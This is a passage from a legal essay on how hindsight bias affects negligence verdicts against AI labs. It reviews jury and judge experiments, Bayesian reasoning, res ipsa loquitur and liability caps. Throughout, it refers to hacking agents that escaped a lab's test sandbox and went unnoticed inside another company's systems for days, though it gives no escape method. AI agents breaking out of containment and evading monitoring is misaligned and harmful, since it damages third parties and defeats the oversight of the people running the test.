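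The experiment has several weaknesses. The participants were students who decided alone, and nobody told the trial groups that the bakery had the burden of proof, an instruction that would have helped the city. People may also approach a committee's decision to spend money differently from a trial's decision to assign blame. Some participants may have decided on liability first and then picked a probability to match, which would explain why people who reached the same decision gave such similar estimates in every group. The experiment cannot show which group judged the flood risk more accurately. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate the risk of disasters that have not happened yet. Even if they do, a defendant had to decide as the committee did, without knowing the outcome.

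Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne studied punitive damages, which American juries can award to punish reckless conduct on top of compensating the victim. *What Juries Can't Do Well*, by Hastie and Viscusi, compares the decisions of 277 citizens recruited by a survey firm with those of 95 state judges. Participants read about a railway that federal officials had ordered to stop using a stretch of track until it made repairs. Some decided whether to lift the order. Others learned that trains had lawfully kept running and that an accident had polluted a river, and they decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages. Among the citizens, 33 per cent of the first group and 67 per cent of the second ruled against the railway.

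Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, examined the original materials and found that the two groups had read different facts. The group deciding before the accident read that derailments usually did little harm, and that a typical train had about a hundred cars, at most one of which carried detergent, the only cargo likely to poison the river. The other group read none of this, but did read that a detergent spill had devastated a trout hatchery and that the railway had already been found negligent. Any of these differences could have produced more verdicts against the railway, even without hindsight bias.

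Lempert also points out that the 67 per cent figure combines people who answered as jurors with those who answered as ordinary citizens. Among those who answered as jurors, the figure rose from 37 to 59 per cent. Exxon, which was appealing against punitive damages of about $5 billion for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, had helped to fund the research. Lempert vouches for Hastie's integrity and bases the criticism on the study's design. That criticism is convincing enough that the railway study should not be used to measure how strongly hindsight affects jurors, although its results are in the same direction as those of the drawbridge experiment.

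Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, kept the facts about the decision the same and used a larger sample, running ten online experiments with 2,043 people in the United States. They published their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. The farmer has paid for flood protection since then, but this year expects no flood and spends the money on new kitchens. The river stays low in one ending, while in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and two children.

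People who read the fatal ending thought the flood had been more likely and the farmer more negligent, even though the story called the downpour unexpected. For negligence, the effect had a Cohen's d of 0.61. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Knowing the outcome usually changes perceived likelihood less than it does in this story. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, with average effects of 0.39 and 0.35. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that about 65 per cent of people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who does not, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.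 So hindsight typically has a moderate effect on what people think, and many jurors would reach the same verdict whether or not they knew the outcome.

Kneer and Skoczen also tested whether participants thought the ending should matter, and tried three ways of reducing its influence. The table shows how much participants' judgments differed between the harmless and fatal endings in each version of the flood experiment.

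| What participants read | Likelihood of flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ending only | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Two farmers, one with each ending | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| One ending, after first estimating the risk | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Both possible endings, then which one happened | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending, plus an expert who put the risk at 5 per cent | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

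When participants compared a lucky and an unlucky farmer side by side, the difference in perceived likelihood almost disappeared, and about four in five people rated the two farmers equally negligent. Most people evidently don't believe luck should decide whether someone was negligent, but it influences them when they see only one outcome, as a jury does.

Only about half of the participants, however, would have punished the two farmers equally. Further analysis suggested that the fatal ending increased blame mainly by making the flood seem more predictable and the farmer therefore more negligent. About two-thirds of its effect on punishment, by contrast, did not depend on those judgments. A bad outcome might therefore hurt a lab more when a court is setting a penalty than when it is deciding whether the lab was careless.

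Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome did not significantly reduce the effect of knowing it. Showing them both outcomes or giving them the expert's figure worked better. With either method, the remaining effect on judgments of negligence was too small to distinguish from chance. A second story, about a driver speeding through an intersection, gave similar results.

Kamin and Rachlinski's instruction may have failed because their judge only told people to imagine that things had gone differently, whereas Kneer and Skoczen wrote out the alternative for them. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in earlier experiments where this approach had worked, participants had to give reasons why another outcome might have occurred. The result with the expert is less reassuring for a real trial, in which the other side would call an expert with a higher number. The effect of 0.28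 in a group of 169 people could also be real, although it was not statistically significant.

### Whether judges do better

In a 2016 study, Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case, either with or without its outcome (summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*). Judges who knew the outcome found the harm significantly more foreseeable, which made them more likely to find the defendant negligent. The judges in the study were 31 on average and had one to eight years of trial experience, so the result may not hold for senior judges. But they were professionals deciding whether a defendant was negligent, which is also the central question in a containment case, though they decided it under criminal law.

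The effect appeared only for the specific harm that occurred. When Oeberst and Goeckenjan asked how foreseeable it had been that some harm would result, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. In a containment case, hindsight might therefore have less effect on judgments about whether hacking agents could break into somebody's computers than on judgments about whether they could do so through one particular server. Once an expert has drawn the agents' route on a diagram, it looks much easier to predict than it was. This would add a practical reason for courts to be careful about how much detail they include when describing an escape.

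That reading goes a little beyond the evidence, because the two groups may have understood the general question differently. Oeberst and Goeckenjan point out that judges who knew the outcome probably took "harm" to mean the actual harm, while the others had to guess. Finding no difference also does not prove that there was none.

In the railway study, knowing about the accident seems to have affected judges' rulings much less than jurors'. Fifteen per cent of the judges ruled against the railway before the accident and 25 per cent after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the judges' estimates of how likely a serious accident had been, which Lempert reports, rose almost as much as the jurors' did.

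| Group | Ruled against railway, before accident | After accident | Average estimated chance of accident, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answering as jurors | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

The judges' estimates rose by 16 percentage points and the jurors' by 19. Judges started lower, so their estimates rose proportionally more. Hindsight may not explain the whole rise in either case, because the two groups had read different facts. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that judges are better than jurors at disregarding a known outcome.

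The judges applied the legal test better than the jurors did. Punitive damages require recklessness, which is much worse than negligence. Hastie and Viscusi found that no judge who knew of the accident ruled against the railway if the judge's own estimates put the benefit of repairs at less than about 3.6 times their cost. A judge could therefore overestimate the risk considerably without changing the verdict. An ordinary negligence claim has no such margin under the Hand formula.

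*Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) provides the best evidence that judges can resist the influence of knowing the outcome. American police usually need probable cause, a good enough reason to expect evidence of a crime, before they search someone's property. In three experiments with 900 state and federal judges, some judges decided whether to authorise a search. Others decided whether to admit evidence from a search that had already taken place, so they knew what the police had found. Both groups made similar rulings, but hindsight did seem to affect the judges' estimates of how likely the search had been to succeed.

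The same researchers had found this contrast in earlier work. In one story, a police officer smelled what might have been methamphetamine in a car parked outside a rock concert. About 24 per cent of judges would have authorised a search. Other judges learned that an unauthorised search had turned up ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon. Of these, 28 per cent found that the officer had had probable cause, but the difference was not significant.

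The judges did much worse when the researchers asked for a prediction. They read about a court that had penalised a prisoner for bringing a baseless lawsuit, were told one of three results on appeal, and said which result they would have expected. Of those told that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, 82 per cent said they would have expected it to be upheld, compared with only 28 per cent of those told that the appeal court had cancelled it.

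The legal rules probably explain much of this difference. A judge deciding whether police had probable cause can compare the facts with a large body of precedent and does not have to estimate the odds that the search would succeed. Negligence law gives much less guidance, and it requires the judge to assess how likely the harm was. If knowing the outcome has changed the judge's sense of that risk, the judge will find it hard to keep the change out of the ruling, which is consistent with what happened to the German judges.

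Small samples are another reason for the mixed results. The ten-point rise in judges' verdicts against the railway was not statistically significant, but Hastie and Viscusi say it almost certainly would have been if they had studied more judges. Strohmaier and colleagues say that research on legal professionals generally uses samples that are too small, and they ran two much larger studies of insolvency specialists. Most of the participants were lawyers or other practitioners, and more than four-fifths investigated or decided claims against company directors as part of their work.

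In the first study, 727 European professionals read about a new chief executive's risky plan to rescue a failing company. Half of them also learned that the company had gone bankrupt. The researchers excluded anyone who had read the case too quickly, leaving 633. Knowing the outcome raised the average estimate of the chance of bankruptcy only from 48.5 to 52.1 per cent, an effect size of 0.20. It had a much larger effect on the plan's average rating, which worsened from 4.8 to 6.2 on a scale where 11 was worst. Participants who knew about the bankruptcy also held the chief executive more legally responsible, at 2.8 out of 7 compared with 2.4 for the others.

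The second study began with 1,002 professionals from around the world and used 836 of their responses. This time some participants learned that the company had recovered. They rated the plan 2.5 on a seven-point scale where higher scores were worse. Those who did not know the outcome rated it 3.6, and those who knew of the bankruptcy rated it 4.5. All three groups judged essentially the same decision, so the difference in ratings is a clear case of outcome bias. The estimated chance of bankruptcy also rose, from 34.0 to 41.9 per cent.

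In the second study, knowing the outcome had no effect on ratings of legal responsibility, but the researchers had changed how they measured it. Even participants who did not know the outcome read a description of the bankruptcy and said how responsible the executive would be if it happened. The researchers had also removed a question about negligence. The result therefore doesn't show that professionals can ignore a real bankruptcy, although it fits with Kneer and Skoczen's finding that people's judgments differ less when everyone has considered the same possible outcomes.

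In both studies, professionals who believed more strongly in free will judged the plan more harshly than their colleagues did after learning of the bankruptcy. The news affected their view of the plan almost twice as much as it affected the view of people with weaker beliefs. Belief in free will made no difference when the company recovered, so Strohmaier and colleagues suggest that a wish to blame somebody helps drive the bias.

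Only 49 participants in the first study and 24 in the second were judges, so the results mainly concern the lawyers and investigators who prepare such cases. They still help predict what would happen to a containment claim, since OpenAI's and Hugging Face's lawyers might well settle it, and they too would know how the test had ended.

Other comparisons favour judges, though not on every point. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that almost 500 jury-eligible citizens misapplied the rules of negligence, and that state judges were less prone to mistaken beliefs about risk. But in *How Do Judges Think about Risk?*, Viscusi (1999) found that a sample of almost 100 judges still showed a form of hindsight bias about accidents. On this evidence, a lab would probably be safer with a judge than a jury, mainly because a judge is more likely to apply the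 legal test correctly.

### From floods and railways to AI agents

These experiments concern familiar dangers, such as floods, derailments and failing companies, rather than AI agents. *Hindsight bias and law*, a systematic review, lists medical malpractice, forensic investigation, negligence, patents and criminal law as areas the bias affects. Patent law may offer the closest comparison to a containment failure. Courts deciding whether an invention deserves a patent ask whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person beforehand, but a clever solution, like a clever way out of a sandbox, often looks obvious once somebody has explained it.

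The size of the bias is hard to predict for a containment failure, which may have been much less likely than the drawbridge flood. Suppose that hindsight added four percentage points to the lab's 2 per cent risk, as it did in the drawbridge experiment. Jurors would then put the risk at 6 per cent and find that the lab should have paid for stronger isolation. If hindsight instead raised the estimate by the same proportion as in that experiment, they would put it at about 2.8 per cent and the lab would win. The experiments don't settle which is more realistic, but labs have some reason to worry, because Viscusi found that jurors' mistakes were particularly large for accidents that were unlikely but very costly.

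A reliable record of past accidents would help jurors judge the risk. Lempert imagines a vaccine that has caused one serious reaction in every 50,000 doses across 20 million uses. A jury that knew this figure might not overestimate the risk, even when the claimant had been injured. Labs have no such record for their sandboxes. An expert could still offer a figure, as the expert in the strawberry farm story did, but the claimant's lawyer would ask where it came from.

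Hastie and Viscusi expect juries to be especially harsh in such cases. They cite research showing that people overreact to risks that are new, widely publicised or outside their control. People also dislike uncertain odds, and would rather face a known risk of 2 in 1,000 than an even chance that the risk is 1 or 3 in 1,000. Hastie and Viscusi infer that jurors will be least forgiving when a defendant could not have known the odds, which is arguably when it most deserves leniency. They base this prediction on general research on risk and did not test it in their railway study. Lempert replies that a trial gives the defendant a chance to put an unusual accident in context.

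Unfamiliar technology could also weaken hindsight bias. Oeberst and Goeckenjan explain that the bias comes from working out why something happened, and that it does not occur when people lack the mental resources to do so. Jurors who had no idea how the agents got out might find the escape baffling. But they would probably not stay baffled through a trial, because the claimant has to prove what caused its loss. The claimant's expert would take them through the escape step by step, leaving out the thousands of actions that led nowhere. A clearer account would make the escape seem more predictable.

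How strongly jurors react may also depend on what the agents did after escaping. Hugging Face's costs from the July attack are much less likely to provoke a desire for punishment than the deaths of two children in a flood. If escaped agents had shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient had died, the strawberry farm results would be a better guide. Judges might also react to the severity of the harm. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which judges thought a person had acted more intentionally when the consequences were severe than when they were moderate.

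A real trial also differs from all these experiments in ways that could help a lab. The lab's lawyers would have days to show the jury what the engineers knew when they designed the test, whereas the railway jurors watched a 15-minute video. Jurors would also discuss the case with one another. Lempert thinks both differences could reduce the bias, which is plausible, but none of the mock jurors in these experiments deliberated, so the size of the effect in a real jury room is uncertain.

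Hindsight would matter less if the claimant had identified a cheap precaution, such as the engineer on call in the earlier example. A juror who put the chance of failure at 2 per cent and one who put it at 6 per cent because of hindsight would both find the lab careless for not having an engineer on call. But they would disagree about the $5 million isolation system, and a lab could reasonably fear that the jury's verdict on that question depended on knowing how the test had ended.

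## When the outcome may count as evidence, and how courts can limit its influence

Jurors are sometimes right to let the escape influence their verdict. Careless labs presumably lose control of their agents more often than careful labs do, so a containment failure is some evidence of carelessness. That evidence is weaker if careful labs often fail too.

### What a failure can prove

Suppose that before learning how a test ended, a juror thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the lab was careless. The juror also believes that a test has a 10 per cent chance of a containment failure if the lab is careless and a 2 per cent chance if it is careful. Out of 1,000 such tests, careless labs would run 300 and have 30 failures, while careful labs would run 700 and have 14. Careless labs would account for 30 of the 44 failures, so a juror who learns that containment failed should raise the estimate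 of carelessness from 30 to about 68 per cent.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule. The juror starts with the odds of carelessness, here 3 to 7, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a failure if the lab was careless divided by the chance if it was careful. The ratio here is five, so the new odds are 15 to 7. The next table changes only how often careful labs fail.

| Chance that a careful lab's test fails | Chance that the lab was careless, given a failure |
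|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 2% | 68% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 8% | 35% |
| 10% | 30% |

In the last row, careful and careless labs fail equally often, so the failure is not evidence either way and the estimate stays at 30 per cent. Civil claimants have to show that carelessness is more likely than not. In this example, the failure would raise the estimate above 50 per cent only if careful labs failed in fewer than about 4.3 per cent of their tests.

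The result also depends on the juror's starting estimate, and Wittlin describes a dispute over what that should be. Some scholars, including Richard Posner, want jurors to start from even odds, which in this example would produce a final estimate of 83 per cent. Wittlin would have them start from how common carelessness is in general and then adjust for the harm. A juror who does this must take care not to count the accident twice. If she starts by assuming that companies are seldom sued without good reason, she has already taken the accident into account.

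The kind of failure also matters. Wittlin compares a patient whose surgeons left a sponge inside with one who died of a heart attack after an operation. The death is worse, but the sponge is much stronger evidence of malpractice, because careful surgeons almost never leave sponges behind, while their patients do sometimes have heart attacks. Similarly, an escape through a connection that an engineer forgot to close would be stronger evidence of negligence than an escape through a flaw nobody knew about.

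The size of a loss can be evidence too. A client whose "safe" investment loses 2 per cent has little reason to suspect the adviser, but one who loses 99 per cent has plenty. In July, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for more than two days without OpenAI noticing. That delay is better evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than about its sandbox.

Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, explains when an accident is evidence of what the defendant knew. The defendant must have been in a position to know about the danger, and must now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything it knew. Sanchirico illustrates this with a proposed experiment in which a coin toss decides between two urns, one with 75 red balls and 25 black ones, the other with the reverse. One group privately sees a ball drawn from the chosen urn and put back. A second group, which did not see that ball, then sees a red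 ball drawn from the same urn. The second group should now think the urn is probably the mostly red one, and so raise its estimate of the probability that the first group also saw red from 50 to 62.5 per cent. If red stands for danger, the second draw is the accident and the first group is the defendant. An accident therefore makes it somewhat more likely that a well-informed defendant had already seen a warning sign.

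A lab meets both of Sanchirico's conditions, since it knows its own models better than anyone else and has good reason not to disclose their faults. But the escape is only a substitute for direct evidence of what the lab knew, so it adds much less once jurors have seen the sandbox's settings, the earlier test results and the alerts.

The outcome is not evidence of whether a known risk was acceptable. Wittlin imagines a father who takes half of his children's savings to a casino and bets it on black at roulette. His chance of losing is 52.6 per cent, and the bet is equally imprudent whether he wins or loses. Similarly, if both sides agreed that a hacking test had a 2 per cent chance of failing, the failure could not help the jury decide whether the lab should have taken that risk. A juror who relied on the failure for that purpose would be showing outcome bias.

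American courts sometimes keep outcomes from the jury altogether. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer had shot a driver who, by the officer's account, reached quickly into his coat. A majority of the federal appeals court held that the jury should not have learned that the driver was unarmed, because the officer had not known it. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. A court hearing a negligence claim cannot hide the outcome completely, since the claimant has to prove damage.

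### Accidents that imply negligence

Some accidents are such strong evidence of carelessness that the claimant needs little else. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an upper window of a shop and hit a man in the street. He could not show what anybody had done wrong, but the English court allowed his claim because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone is careless. Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

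Under section 17 of the Restatement (Third), a jury may infer negligence from an accident of a type that ordinarily happens because people in the defendant's position were negligent. A negligence claimant otherwise has to identify a particular careless act, but does not have to under this rule. The jury may still find for the defendant.

Wittlin treats the rule as an extreme case of the reasoning in the Bayesian example, where the likelihood ratio is so high that the accident alone can justify a verdict. The rule also pressures the defendant to explain what happened. It dates from a time when claimants could not demand a defendant's documents. They now can, but a lab facing an inference of negligence would still have more reason to produce its records quickly.

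American courts have applied the rule to sponges left in patients, cars that run off empty roads and farm animals that get onto highways. The animal cases are the closest comparison to a containment failure. In a 1995 case, Nebraska's Supreme Court accepted that livestock would not ordinarily escape onto a public road unless someone had been negligent. Courts can say this with confidence because centuries of experience have shown that good fences usually hold, but nobody has comparable experience with sandboxes built to contain AI hacking agents.

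### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Many American states have a similar rule for defective products, under which a clear malfunction can be enough evidence of a defect to get a claimant to the jury. Ramakrishnan would adapt this rule for negligence claims about AI models, which would let a claimant reach the jury without calling an expert.

Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. One covers behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, such as a crime. The other covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by the model's users or third parties. Both definitions cover the standard example of a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide.

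Part of the argument is that such behaviour is itself a strong sign of negligence, because a careful developer would probably have detected the problem. Another part is that, although a claimant might eventually prove breach, the expense of doing so lowers the claim's settlement value.

Ramakrishnan also emphasises that the labs know much more about their models than courts, regulators or even academic specialists do. Claimants may struggle to find an expert who is both competent and willing to testify. Many independent testers used to work at the labs, and may still own shares in them or have friends there. Their organisations also depend on the labs for access to models. Ramakrishnan's example is METR, some of whose staff came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. METR later investigated the July attack at OpenAI's invitation. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.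 A claimant could therefore obtain all the relevant documents and still have nobody to explain them to a jury.

This difficulty is probably smaller in a containment case than in one about a chatbot. Plenty of security specialists outside the labs understand sandboxes, and many quickly criticised OpenAI's. The claimant would have more trouble finding someone to testify about how likely a particular model was to try to escape.

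A hacking test also fits the first definition awkwardly. Breaking into a company's servers would be a crime if a person did it, but OpenAI had told its agents to hack and had left off the filters that would have stopped them. Their success at hacking is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was careless. The failure was in the containment, and the second definition handles that better because outsiders reasonably expect a lab's test to stay off their computers.

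Under either definition, a court would assume that careful labs seldom have such failures, but a new technology has no record to support this. The table above shows how much depends on that assumption. If labs with quite different precautions have all had failures, careful labs may fail often, or the whole industry may be careless, and a count of failures cannot show which.

A lab could supply part of the missing record itself. Suppose it had run 40 earlier tests in the same sandbox without a failure. If each test had a 10 per cent chance of failing at a careless lab and a 2 per cent chance at a careful one, the probability of 40 successes would be about 1.5 per cent at the careless lab and 45 per cent at the careful one. A juror who initially saw a 30 per cent chance that the lab was careless should lower that to about 7 per cent after taking account of the 40 successes and the one failure.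 This assumes that the tests were alike, which would be wrong if the latest model was much better at hacking than the earlier ones.

Claimants with little evidence beyond the failure itself would need Ramakrishnan's rule most, but jurors in those cases would also have little evidence to counter their hindsight. A sensible court might start by applying the rule to failures like the forgotten connection, where ordinary experience of computer security suggests that somebody was careless.

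### Whether verdicts need correcting

Courts should know how far hindsight distorts verdicts before they try to correct for it. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, doubts that hindsight gives claimants much of an advantage overall, because other features of the system favour defendants. One is that jurors often distrust people who sue. In a study of Delaware jurors who had heard claims against businesses, four out of five agreed that people are too quick to sue, and only a third thought that most people who sue have legitimate grievances.

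Medical cases support the same conclusion. In a 1997 study, anaesthesiologists reviewed 12 scenarios drawn from real trials and disagreed significantly with the jury in five. In four of these, the jury had cleared a doctor whose care the anaesthesiologists considered inappropriate. Another study found that doctors won 58 per cent of the claims that an insurer's own consultants had classified as indefensible.

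Some mental shortcuts also help defendants. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will go wrong. Jurors might therefore overlook how small risks from thousands of agents add up over a whole test, and so underestimate the risk the lab took.

Most victims of negligence never sue. Peters cites a California study in which one in ten negligently injured patients made a claim, and a New York study that found one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. Careless defendants therefore pay for only a fraction of the harm they do, and a bias that makes them lose more often in court may bring their total payments closer to the full amount of that harm. Removing the bias when so few victims sue could make people less careful.

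Sanchirico adds that some of the measured bias may be reasonable inference. In Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment, people in the trial groups might sensibly have assumed that the city, which had been operating the bridge, knew more about its dangers than the witnesses revealed. A correction based on the full difference between the groups would then be too large.

These arguments are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that hindsight is harmless in a containment case. Jurors may be less sympathetic to an AI company than to a doctor. Peters is also concerned with whether the system as a whole encourages enough care, but a lab that loses a close case because of hindsight has suffered an injustice even if careless labs escaped liability because their victims never sued.

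### Warnings and alternative endings

Warning jurors about hindsight bias is the simplest remedy, but on its own it seems to do little. According to Peters, telling people about the bias or urging them to resist it did not substantially reduce it in experiments. Paying people modest sums for accurate answers did not help either, probably because the process is largely unconscious and people cannot tell which part of their judgment to correct.

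A defence lawyer may do better by warning jurors against hindsight. In a 1998 experiment by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington, 57 per cent of those who knew the outcome thought a board's decision was negligent, compared with 29 per cent of those who did not. When the defence lawyer told jurors that the claimant wanted them to be "Monday-morning quarterbacks" and appealed to them not to second-guess the board, the 57 per cent figure fell to 37 per cent, removing about 70 per cent of the effect. In the drawbridge experiment, however, a defence lawyer's arguments made no significant difference.

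Peters presents the 1998 result as the effect of an appeal to jurors' sense of justice. The experimenters thought the appeal worked because the lawyer had given jurors another story to consider. Other studies support their explanation, since the most reliable way to reduce hindsight bias is to make people think concretely about other ways events could have turned out.

In one of these studies, Jordan Lowe and Philip Reckers asked members of an Arizona jury pool to rate an auditor's work. Those who did not know what happened next gave an average rating of 4.91, while those who knew that the audited company had gone bankrupt gave an average of 2.97. A third group also knew of the bankruptcy, but first estimated the chances of two better outcomes and suggested another of their own. Their average was 4.21, so the exercise removed almost two-thirds of the difference. In a study of neuropsychologists,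 listing one piece of evidence for each of three possible diagnoses reduced the bias to a level that was not statistically significant.

One study found that explaining a single alternative outcome removed the bias, but another found that asking people for too many alternatives made it worse. Wittlin notes that people who find it hard to think of alternatives may conclude that none was plausible. A lab's lawyer should therefore describe one or two realistic alternatives in detail. For example, the agents might have spent the whole test on the assigned tasks, or an early probe of the sandbox might have triggered an alert that an engineer saw.

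Another advantage of this remedy is that jurors can still use the failure as evidence. To apply Bayes' rule, they need to compare how often careful labs fail with how often careless ones do, and people often overlook the first rate. Thinking about how the same test could have ended well draws their attention to it.

Courts would still have to adapt the method. Participants in the successful experiments usually wrote down alternatives or estimated their probability. Jeffrey Rachlinski thought such exercises were too intrusive for a courtroom, and Wittlin accepts that judges can hardly force jurors to do them. A judge sitting without a jury could do them alone before deciding on breach, so the method is especially practical in England.

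### Keeping the outcome from jurors and experts

A judge can also split the trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent before they hear how badly the claimant was hurt. In a mock-trial experiment that Peters cites, defendants won more often when the trial was split, but the claimants who won received more money. The severity of an injury can affect how people judge the care that preceded it. In another study, anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases in which something had gone wrong. Ratings of appropriate care fell by 31 per cent when the reviewers read that the injury was permanent rather than temporary.

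Splitting the trial would help a lab less than it would help a surgeon, because the jury would still know that the agents had escaped. It would help a lab most if somebody had died. In Hugging Face's case, the judge could keep the $100 million demand out of the first stage, but would probably have to let jurors hear how long the attack lasted, because that bears on whether the monitoring was adequate.

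Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed a more radical version in 1998. Jurors would learn the defendant's options and decide which one it should have chosen, without knowing which it did choose. In one of their examples, a food-processing plant can treat its waste with a chemical that reduces the risk of infection but increases the risk of cancer. The method works only if either choice could have led to the lawsuit. It would not work for a dispute over whether a lab should have used stronger isolation, because jurors who knew that agents had escaped would guess that it hadn't. It might work if the lab's choice was between testing a model's full hacking ability and releasing it with less testing, since either could lead to a break-in at another company.

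Courts or lawyers could apply the same idea to experts by giving a security specialist the plans for a test without revealing how it ended. The support for this is indirect. It comes from the hindsight experiments and from the anaesthesiologists, whose expertise did not stop the outcome from influencing them. An expert could review the plans for several tests, only some of which had failed, and say which precautions each plan lacked. If the expert identified the missing precaution without knowing that agents had exploited its absence, that would be strong evidence for the claimant.

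This would be difficult for the July attack, because any qualified specialist would recognise it, but easier for a less publicised failure, especially if the court appointed the expert before either side had explained the case. Otherwise, each side could hire experts who knew the outcome, and a jury might find their more detailed accounts more persuasive.

### Records and custom

Before running a test, a lab can guard against hindsight bias by recording the risks it expects, the precautions it has considered and its reasons for rejecting any of them. Wittlin cites an experiment in which people who could easily calculate the odds beforehand showed no hindsight bias. Nobody can calculate the odds of an escape so precisely, but a written estimate with reasons would at least give jurors a starting point other than the outcome. They would also have less need to infer what the lab knew from the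 accident itself. If the record described how the engineers expected the test to end, the lab's lawyer could use it to show that the alternative outcomes presented at trial were not invented for the trial.

A lab could abuse this by recording reassuringly low estimates. A jury would have more reason to trust an estimate if its author had shown it to someone with the power to stop the test, and if the lab's earlier estimates had proved roughly accurate. Even an honest record might not fully protect a careful lab. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) assumes that a biased judge underestimates an auditor's effort even when the auditor has documented it. The paper does not test this assumption, but it is plausible, since a judge who knows that the audited company went bankrupt may suspect that the auditor missed the larger problem.

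Deferring to custom would avoid some of these difficulties, because jurors would ask whether the lab had done what others in the industry did before the accident. Rachlinski recommends that courts rely on custom more often for this reason, and Mississippi's Supreme Court has given the same reason for deferring to custom in medical cases. Peters would first try measures that do not favour either side so clearly, such as splitting trials and giving jurors better instructions. Peters's approach seems right for AI labs, because making custom decisive would largely let a handful of defendants set their own standard.

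### Liability caps and a gross-negligence standard

Legislatures could instead protect defendants by capping their liability or by making them liable only for gross negligence, which is a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. Bigus and Georgiou use a mathematical model to show why neither change is likely to correct for hindsight bias.

Their model concerns auditors, but a simplified version can be applied to a lab. Suppose that a containment failure would cost other people $100 million, and that a lab spending *x* million dollars on containment has a 1/(1 + *x*) chance of failure. The sum of containment spending and expected harm is lowest when the lab spends $9 million. The chance of failure is then 10 per cent, so the expected harm is $10 million and the total is $19 million. A court with perfect judgment would therefore set the standard of care at $9 million.

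Suppose that after a failure, a mildly biased judge gives the lab credit for only 60 per cent of what it spent. The lab would have to spend $15 million to be credited with $9 million. Alternatively, it could accept that it will lose in court and choose the spending that minimises its total cost, including damages. It will take whichever course is cheaper.

| Rule and judge | Spending needed to avoid liability | Lowest total cost if the lab accepts liability | What the lab spends on containment |
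|---|---|---|---|
| $9m standard, no bias | $9m | $19m | $9m |
| $9m standard, mild bias | $15m | $19m | $15m |
| $9m standard, severe bias (40% credit) | $22.5m | $19m | $9m |
| Mild bias, damages capped at $81m | $15m | $17m | $15m |
| Mild bias, damages capped at $49m | $15m | $13m | $6m |
| Mild bias, standard lowered to $6m | $10m | $19m | $10m |
| Mild bias, standard lowered to $3m | $5m | $19m | $5m |
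| Mild bias, standard raised to $12m | $20m | $19m | $9m |

Mild bias makes the lab spend too much. A high cap on damages doesn't change that, while a low cap makes it cheaper for the lab to spend too little and accept liability. Lowering the standard works only if the reduction exactly offsets the bias, which in this example requires a standard of $5.4 million. A legislature could not know the right figure.

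When bias is severe, satisfying the judge becomes so expensive that the lab stops trying. It spends the efficient $9 million and pays for any harm, much as it would under strict liability. Training that made the judge only mildly biased would raise the lab's spending from $9 million to $15 million. Bigus and Georgiou conclude that legislatures in countries without punitive damages should consider raising the standard of care, because a sufficiently high standard has the same effect as severe bias.

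The model assumes that defendants know how biased the judge will be and can pay for the harm they cause. A lab cannot know the judge's bias, and it might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. The advice about raising the standard also does not apply in the United States, where hindsight may lead a court to find the defendant reckless and award punitive damages. If losing in court cost the lab twice the actual loss, accepting liability would cost it at least $27.3 million. A lab facing a severely biased judge would then spend $22.5 million on containment to avoid liability, and training that made the judge's bias mild would reduce that spending to $15 million.

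## Telling a novel failure from an unreasonable precaution

Even a judge with no hindsight bias would need a way to decide which dangers a lab should have known about before its test. English lawyers usually start from *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a Court of Appeal case about two hospital patients.

### The invisible cracks

On 13 October 1947, two men named Roe and Woolley had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. The same anaesthetist, Dr Graham, gave both men spinal injections that left them permanently paralysed from the waist down.

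The anaesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules whose outsides were not sterile, so a needle could pick up germs while the anaesthetist filled the syringe. To prevent this, a senior colleague of Graham's had started soaking the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, and Graham did the same. He knew that phenol leaking into a cracked ampoule would be a "terribly serious danger", and he checked every ampoule for cracks before using it. But the trial judge found that phenol had seeped into both men's anaesthetic through cracks too fine to see or feel.

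Dyeing the phenol would probably have saved them. Some hospitals dyed theirs an inky colour so that any leak would show. Lord Justice Somervell said this would have required no more of Graham than "the speaking of a sentence" to a nurse.

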